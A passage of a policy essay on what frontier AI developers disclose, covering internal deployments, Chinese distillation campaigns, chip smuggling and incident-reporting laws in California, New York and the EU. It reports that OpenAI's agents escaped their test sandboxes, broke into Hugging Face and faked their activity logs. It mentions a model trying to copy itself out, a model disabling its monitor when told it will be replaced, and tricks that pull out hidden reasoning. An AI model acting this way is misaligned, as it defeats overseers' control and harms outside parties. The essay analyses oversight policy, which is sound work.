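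The company itself decides whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, and its measurements do not always make the answer clear. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. Shortly before Mythos 5.2 appeared in November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to that decision but agreed with the company's ratings for biological weapons and misalignment. He also asked what result in the biology tests would have triggered a stricter rating. Unless companies disclose this, officials cannot tell from the results in a card how close the model came to the threshold.

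### Models used only inside the company

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, but they can use the model for important work before then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) describes that model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour period of testing for misbehaviour. Outsiders learned of these uses when the companies announced the models. If a company never announces a model, it might not publish a card for it.

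*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes what companies should report about such work. It focuses on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, safety testing and producing training data for other models. The proposal covers any model that a company uses for these tasks, even if customers can use it too, because a flaw in such a model could affect the systems it helps to build.

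They sort the information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and pick out four questions as the most valuable for the least burden:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the systems that train its leading models does a human expert review, and how?

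Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changes significantly. They prefer a regular report to an extra section in a system card because internal work continues between releases. Companies would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators in confidence.

They acknowledge that reporting has drawbacks. A report could reveal research plans to rivals or weaknesses to attackers, and a company that shows it is moving computing power into automated research might prompt its competitors to do the same. Keeping reports confidential addresses much of this. It does less to ease a company's fear that a regulator will dislike what it reads, which may lead the company to avoid examining its own practices closely.

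Verification is the harder problem. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that someone could later prove false. This seems optimistic for internal models, because outsiders are least likely to discover the truth about them. Letting outsiders examine the systems is a better safeguard. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

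Anthropic's August risk report already discusses unreleased models and describes how the company monitors internal use, though the public version has redactions. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, but it worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Reviewers working from a company's own report can judge whether its reasoning is coherent, but they are unlikely to find an incident that the company left out.

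None of the four priority questions is about what has gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues write that companies could usefully disclose recent internal incidents, such as a model's attempt to copy itself out of the company's systems, but their longer list of questions does not cover these either. A developer could therefore answer every question on the list without disclosing such an incident.

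## Telling Washington about foreign rivals: distillation and chip smuggling

Developers have volunteered far more about their Chinese competitors than about incidents inside their own companies. Since January 2025 they have repeatedly told Washington that Chinese AI companies copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They have often named the companies and counted the accounts involved. Few people object to distillation itself, because developers routinely use it to train smaller, cheaper models from their own large ones. The developers complain that Chinese companies secretly use it on competitors' models, against the terms of service.

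### How a competitor copies a model

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab first needs accounts that seem to belong to someone elsewhere. It usually gets them from a proxy service, a reseller that opens thousands of accounts with false identities or stolen payment cards and passes its customers' requests through them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

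The lab then sends Claude a huge number of questions about a skill it wants to copy, such as programming, and saves the answers. It particularly wants Claude's step-by-step reasoning, because a new model can learn the method from it as well as the result. Claude gives users a summary of this reasoning, so distillers try to trick it into writing out the original. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one lab had sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick, and used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Finally, the distilling lab cleans up the saved exchanges and trains its own model to imitate them.

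A single request of this kind looks harmless. It might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its conclusions. Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts may also share payment methods or send requests at coordinated times.

Anthropic compares network addresses and metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request, to work out who is responsible. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. In MiniMax's case, the timing of the traffic also matched the company's published product plans.

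Outsiders can't easily check this evidence, and proxy services make it less clear. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that students, professors and hobbyists also use these services, and that some proxies sell logs of their customers' conversations to AI labs. A lab can therefore train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a question. Some of the accounts Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

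Counting exchanges does not show how many of them a lab used in training. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but an American company can't inspect a Chinese training run to find out what effect they had.

### The accusations from 2025 to 2026

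In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's service for software developers. Microsoft notified OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). The public learned of this in late January 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1, a low-cost reasoning model whose success reduced the value of technology companies by almost $1 trillion. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, first claimed there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but didn't describe it. OpenAI then said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models, though Data Center Dynamics noted that it gave no proof.

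OpenAI was more definite with Congress. An executive told the House Select Committee on China that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting around safeguards to extract reasoning, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. The committee's leaders went further in April 2025, announcing that DeepSeek had trained its model on material "unlawfully obtained" from American models (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had spoken publicly only of indications.

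On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo saying the problem had continued. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. Google published a threat report that month with "distillation" in its title, and Toner (2026) cited the report in Senate testimony alongside the other companies' disclosures. Mahmood told a House hearing in April that xAI had made similar accusations.

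Anthropic published its first detailed account on 23 February. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

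In June Anthropic told senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out an even larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In its September threat report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so the table also shows a daily average, which assumes that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
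|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, although Moonshot's total was higher. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February. Its campaign had probably grown, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it.

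On 8 September, two days before that report, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory listed the models each firm had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Five of the six firms are also on Anthropic's list of seven. The agencies added StepFun and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, so they were not simply repeating that list.

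### Anthropic, Nvidia and the smuggled chips

US export controls forbid companies to sell the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. They do not cover distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). In one of its last acts, the Biden administration extended the controls far beyond China with the AI Diffusion Rule, which governed who could import advanced chips, how many they could have and where they could use them (details in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*).

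In April 2025, before the rule took effect, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to strengthen it and crack down on smuggling. Anthropic wrote that China had "sophisticated smuggling operations" and that documented cases involved chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It said smugglers had hidden processors in fake baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics", Fortune reported. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* traced Anthropic's two stories to real cases, one of a woman caught in 2022 with 200 processors in a prosthetic belly and the other of two men found in 2023 smuggling graphics chips with lobsters. Nvidia had a point about size, since neither case involved the heavy servers that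 companies use to train frontier models. The two cases were therefore poor evidence of smuggling on a scale that would matter.

Prosecutors later provided better evidence of smuggling. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, the Senate Banking Committee cited arrests in November 2025, the closure of what the Justice Department called a "major China-linked" smuggling network in December, and charges against three people in March 2026. A co-founder of Super Micro, a server manufacturer, left its board that March after being indicted on smuggling charges. An indictment is only an accusation, but together these cases make reports of organised smuggling hard to dismiss.

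The evidence on DeepSeek's own chips is weaker. In its 2025 report, the House committee put DeepSeek's supply at more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and said the company "may" have obtained them by evading the controls. CyberScoop reported that an analytics company had estimated a similar number. The committee also wrote to Nvidia to ask how its chips had reached DeepSeek.

Anthropic's smuggling claims also gave the government little new information, because the company was citing public cases to support a policy. Its distillation reports are more useful to officials because they draw on logs that only Anthropic holds.

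Anthropic lost the argument about the rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security). At the end of the year Trump moved to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which were about 18 months behind Nvidia's best.

### What Washington and Beijing did

The government responded to the distillation complaints mainly with warnings. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. PC Gamer reported that the White House planned to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate. It also promised to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable, which Uren mocked as a commitment to explore measures without taking any. According to TechRadar,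 the State Department asked diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, in a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Penalties would have damaged relations with China. The April memo came a month before Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Uren, citing Reuters, writes that in June the administration prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, but held back to avoid raising tensions. By mid-October the administration had still not listed any company over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

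Blacklisting might not have achieved much anyway. Zhipu was already on the list by September 2026, and Anthropic says the company used 273 fraudulent accounts in the preceding months to extract Claude's reasoning. Uren thinks the trade in illicit access is too profitable for the government to dismantle. He argues that the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which the government lifted at the end of June, probably would have stopped Chinese distillers, but only because they stopped everyone from using the models.

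Anthropic's technical defences may have done more. In October it said early results showed that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Congress was still considering what to do in November, when a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China recommended sharing more threat information and penalising companies that illicitly extract American models.

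China's government denied the accusations throughout. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander". In September the Ministry of Commerce said that the advisory was groundless and that distillation was common practice around the world. The ministry also said China would take countermeasures if the United States used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the first accusation in January 2025.

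Distillation is common, as the ministry says and Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't answer the allegation that companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. The ministry also accused the Americans of a double standard, with some justification. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded pirated books to train its models. OpenAI also faces copyright suits. These cases make the companies less sympathetic victims, but they have no bearing on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba did what they are accused of.

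### Self-interest and the evidence

The disclosures help the companies that make them. Many Chinese models are free or cheap, which threatens American companies that have spent billions of dollars on their own and charge for access. Osmonbekov connects the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's planned share sale, since investors will want to know whether Chinese competitors can copy its main product. If the government treats such copying as a national security threat, it may help protect Anthropic's business at public expense.

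Anthropic also used its February account to defend chip controls. It argued that Chinese labs' fast progress, which had made the controls look ineffective, depended "in significant part" on American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the announcement also served to justify the controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar case in July.

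The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. If distillation lets a lab catch up with less computing power, restricting its chips achieves less than supporters of the controls hope. Deciding between these arguments requires knowing how much computing power distillation saves and how much it still needs, and we can't tell either from counts of accounts and exchanges.

These complaints serve the companies' interests, but they still deserve investigation, and there are good reasons to believe the core of them. Microsoft noticed the first suspicious activity before R1 made DeepSeek famous, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Three government agencies have endorsed the accusation, though they may have relied partly on the companies' data.

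The companies have also made embarrassing admissions. Anthropic disclosed that Zhipu's staff had switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards than Fable. OpenAI's memo showed that its defences had not solved the problem. A company seeking government help has a reason to admit that it cannot cope alone, so these admissions are only modest evidence of candour.

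Reports like these can be useful whatever the motive for making them. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy American models' hacking skills before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. The two House committees report that NIST identified a Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at cyberattacks. An official who heard about Zhipu's campaign while it was under way would have had some warning of that capability.

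The weakest claim is about how much China's progress owes to distillation. The September advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported, and the House committees concluded that "much" of the apparent progress rests on it. The published figures show extraction on a huge scale, but they can't establish what Chinese labs would have achieved without it. Anthropic's new safeguards might provide a partial test. If they work as well as the company says and Chinese models keep improving at the same pace, distillation from Claude was probably less important than Anthropic thought. The test would be only partial because the labs could have switched to another American model, as Zhipu did.

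### Compared with notices about their own failures

Anthropic's complaint about Alibaba was fast and specific. The accusation became public in the week of 22 June, 17 to 23 days after the campaign ended on 5 June. Anthropic held Alibaba responsible by name and gave the campaign's dates and the number of accounts and exchanges. It sent the letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

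OpenAI sent Congress its memo about DeepSeek without public prompting. By contrast, Anthropic did not disclose when it had learned of the unauthorised access to Mythos that April, and OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, a congressman had to write to the company to ask roughly how many times its models had reached the open internet from test environments without authorisation (Office of Rep. Casar).

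However, developers have not always been quick to complain about rivals. Microsoft saw the suspicious activity in autumn 2024, but OpenAI began raising its concerns privately shortly after R1 came out in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times, and by then DeepSeek was a commercial threat.

Companies have legitimate reasons for some of the difference in detail. A company can count a distiller's requests in its own logs and publish the total without exposing an unfixed weakness, but after a breach it may not know for weeks what an intruder took. These reasons don't explain why a company would withhold the date it learned of a breach or the name of the agency it told.

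The companies have been most specific about whom they told when they told politicians. OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee, Anthropic wrote to the two senators, and executives from both companies spoke to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to ASIS International. Anthropic's February account does not name any investigators who could trace the payments behind the fraudulent accounts. It mentions only "relevant authorities", which is as vague as the wording in its threat reports. The September advisory makes it likely that the FBI and NSA also received evidence from the companies, but the public record does not show when.

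## The first legal duties to report, and what they leave out

Developers chose the recipient, timing and wording of almost every notice described so far. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has limited that choice by requiring frontier developers to report a narrow class of events to the state. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty that defines the events more broadly. Illinois has also legislated on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

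### What California requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
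2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under two further conditions.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators.

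The developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the office's confidential portal, which also accepts reports from the public.

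SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This deadline is less useful than it looks because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and the first three kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. If a company discovered that someone had stolen a model's weights and feared that the thief would soon use them to hurt people, a literal reading of the law would not require a report until the thief had hurt someone. A prosecutor could argue that this reading defeats the purpose of an emergency deadline.

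Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may share them with the governor, legislators, state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The reporting rules don't require the state to share the reports, or the developer to notify victims or foreign governments.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state could learn from these summaries about models that have no system card yet. However, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the law does not specify what information about internal use the summaries must contain, so a company might comply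 with very little detail.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 percent of revenue. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. According to the committee's analysis, legislators removed both provisions to meet opponents' concerns and limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

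### When a deceptive model counts

The fourth kind of incident is the only one that does not require harm, so it is the state's best chance of an early warning. The model must deceive its own developer, not just a customer or another company, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Two further conditions narrow the category.

The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers often build tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and if they had to report every time a model did so, the office would receive too many test results. For example, a developer doesn't have to report a test in which testers tell a model that they will replace it and it secretly disables its monitor. The exclusion doesn't apply if the model disables its monitor while writing ordinary software for staff.

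SB 53's exemption for evaluations is harder to apply when a model deceives its monitors during a test of something else. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face. But that evaluation measured hacking ability, and the law's phrase "this behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer. On that reading, the company isn't exempt if a model deceives its monitors during a hacking test. A defence lawyer could answer that a test designed to get a model to break into computers also encourages it to hide its tracks.

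The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A programming agent that falsely claims to have checked its work may be evading a control, but this hardly makes 50 deaths more likely. An agent that forges security logs during an unsupervised cyberattack is much more likely to qualify, because it combines two of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk. The law gives little guidance on cases between these two. It does not define "materially" or set a baseline for the increase, and the developer makes the first judgment about whether it must report.

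### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covers the same four kinds of incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to a summary by the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, they will have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an imminent risk to life.

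The event that triggers New York's deadline may matter as much as the deadline being shorter. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier, if it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't extend New York's deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. Since companies tend to learn about incidents gradually, this could bring reports in weeks sooner.

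New York also gives its regulator more power. The department can write rules to implement the law, which might clarify phrases that California's law leaves vague. A large developer needs the department's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Fines start at $1 million for a first violation and can reach $3 million for later ones.

Both states may let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, if one emerges. New York would still require copies of any incident reports, but California's text does not require the federal standard to include a report to the state, so the California office could stop receiving this information. The Trump administration has directed federal agencies to contest state AI laws it considers too burdensome, and it may challenge both laws.

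### Europe's broader definition

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition. An event or fault involving an AI system counts as a serious incident if it causes, "directly or indirectly", one of several harms:

- someone's death or serious harm to someone's health
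- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of California's $1 billion threshold for property damage, and its definition of a serious incident covers harm caused "indirectly", which allows for a long chain of causes. But the definition does not mention stolen weights or hacking, and it refers to AI systems, whereas frontier developers supply models. The Commission's guidelines resolve some of this by counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Commission has also approved a voluntary code of practice.

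LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the guidelines nor the code binds companies or courts, but together they are the most authoritative reading of the Act until a court rules. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines and focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that rejects the Commission's reading would come into conflict with its regulator, but it might win in court.

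A separate duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems. In draft guidance, the European Commission expected this duty to start in August 2026. An amendment then postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement does not apply to the duty on providers of general-purpose models.

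### Three incidents under three laws

Suppose a large developer that sells its models in California, New York and Europe has three incidents in 2027, when both state laws will be in force.

**A hacker copies posts from a company's staff forum, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.** The posts discuss how the company designs its AI, but the hacker takes no model weights and nobody is hurt. Neither California nor New York requires a report, even if the posts are valuable to a competitor or a foreign state. It is less certain whether the EU does. The European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as incidents, but the company could argue that a break-in at a messaging system is not an incident of an AI system. That argument would probably succeed unless the posts helped someone attack a model.

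If a thief copies the weights of a frontier model and nobody is injured, neither California nor New York requires the company to report the theft. Suppose the company discovers the theft on 1 March, someone uses the stolen copy to injure a person in June, and the company learns of the connection on 10 June. It must then report to New York by 13 June and to California by 25 June, 116 days after it discovered the theft.

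Lawyers could disagree about how directly the theft must have caused the injury, especially if the criminal could have got similar help from another model. They could also disagree about when the company discovered the incident, since the theft became reportable only once it had caused an injury. The company may never learn what a thief did with its model. On the Commission's reading, the company would probably have to report the theft itself to the AI Office, even before any injury. A company could object that the Act's own definition requires one of the listed harms, and that copying a file has not yet caused any.

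**An agent breaks into another company's computers.** If the agent does not try to deceive its developer, neither state requires a report unless the intrusion injures somebody or causes a catastrophe. If the agent forges its activity logs to avoid detection, the intrusion might count as the fourth kind of incident. The developer would probably deny that one intrusion demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass death or $1 billion in damage. The state could reply that the law requires increased risk, not a near-catastrophe, and that an agent able to attack outsiders while hiding from its developer is more dangerous than one that cannot.

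The Commission's inclusion of cybersecurity breaches suggests that it would expect the company to report the agent's intrusion. If the model was still in internal testing and not on the European market, the company might argue that the Act does not yet apply.

| Incident | California | New York | EU, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts copied | No report | No report | Probably no report |
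| Weights stolen, nobody hurt | No report | No report | Probably, to the AI Office without undue delay |
| Weights stolen, injury results | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | AI Office, without undue delay |
| Agent enters an outside system openly | No report | No report | Probably, to the AI Office without undue delay |
| Agent enters and deceives its developer | Disputed; 15 days if covered | Disputed; 72 hours if covered | Probably, to the AI Office without undue delay |

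OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July 2026. If that event had qualified for reporting in California, the report would have been due by 4 August. Under New York's rule, it would have been due by 23 July at the latest, and sooner if OpenAI already had grounds for a reasonable belief.

### What is known about actual filings

California has not disclosed whether any company has filed an incident report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It also reported that SB 53 did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. The state therefore does not seem to have expected a report on the OpenAI hack, the best-known agent incident of the year, although a company could have filed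 one voluntarily.

Snow's answer may not settle the legal question. Later in August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an investigation that found OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This is the sort of evidence the clause on deception requires. The office could still conclude that the agents did not demonstrate a large enough increase in catastrophic risk, but it would have to address a stronger case than one based on an intrusion alone.

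OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face incident, KQED reported. This could mean a call to the FBI, and does not show that OpenAI filed a report with California or the EU. There appears to be no public count of reports to the EU's AI Office, or public confirmation that any company filed one over the 2026 incidents.

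Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The advocacy group ARI had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that they reasonably believe the company has broken the law's disclosure rules. It also protects them if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These provisions would do little to protect an employee who wanted to tell the FBI about a breach like the one in 2023, because the law does not require the company to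 report such a breach and stolen forum posts may not create a catastrophic risk.

The attorney general can also investigate without an incident report. Rob Bonta announced an inquiry into the OpenAI hack and subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). A subpoena can produce documents that a short incident report would never include, but officials must first know about the event. They knew about this one because Hugging Face and OpenAI had published accounts of it.

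From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must start sending legislators and the governor anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's attorney general must start publishing similar summaries of whistleblower reports at the same time. If the first incident summary lists no incidents, this could mean that none qualified or that companies failed to report them, and the whistleblower summaries may help to show which. New York's first incident summary is due a year after California's.

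The state's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January whether to update three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. It does not have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident, which has caused most of the problems.

### How narrow the definitions should be

A broad duty to report could produce many reports of little value. Outsiders regularly attack large companies' networks, and AI agents make mistakes constantly. If the law required a report for every attempted intrusion or blocked action, lawyers would file defensively and officials might miss the few cases that needed action. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists how incident information is sorted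 among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

Reports can also expose secrets. A government file on how agents escape or how thieves reach model weights would help other attackers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that even misaligned models could use details of safeguards to evade them. The definitions were also narrow for a political reason. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, then negotiated a law that Newsom would sign. Wiener now believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident.

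These arguments justify leaving out failed attempts and minor errors, but they are much less persuasive for a confirmed theft of weights or an agent's confirmed entry into another organisation's systems. The governor's office refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Even a small office could read dozens of reports with four required items each. If the true number is in the hundreds or thousands, as some researchers suspect, officials would have more work to do but an even stronger reason to want the reports.

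The risk of exposing secrets is a better reason to keep reports confidential than to require none, and California already does this. Confidential files can leak, so the first report could leave out technical details that an attacker might use. The state would still learn that a theft had happened and could ask for more details through a secure channel.

The injury requirement also conflicts with the law's stated purpose. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature says that timely reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". But if a model's weights are stolen, the most useful time to tell officials is before anyone uses the copy to hurt someone. Europe's broader reading avoids this problem as written, although there is no public evidence yet of how well it works.

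Pressure to expand California's law grew after the summer. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that included broader incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover an agent's intrusion into another company's systems, even if nobody was hurt, but not a theft of OpenAI's own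 weights or another breach of its staff forum, because the victim in both cases is the developer.

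## When a user may be planning violence: the Tumbler Ridge case

The new reporting laws mainly concern models that go wrong or fall into the wrong hands. None clearly requires a developer to report a user who writes to a chatbot about shooting people, at least until someone is hurt, so each company decides whether to call the police. In June 2025, OpenAI faced this decision over a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada, and banned her account but did not call the police.

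On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an education assistant before killing herself. At least 25 people were wounded, according to The Decoder.

### What OpenAI knew and who decided

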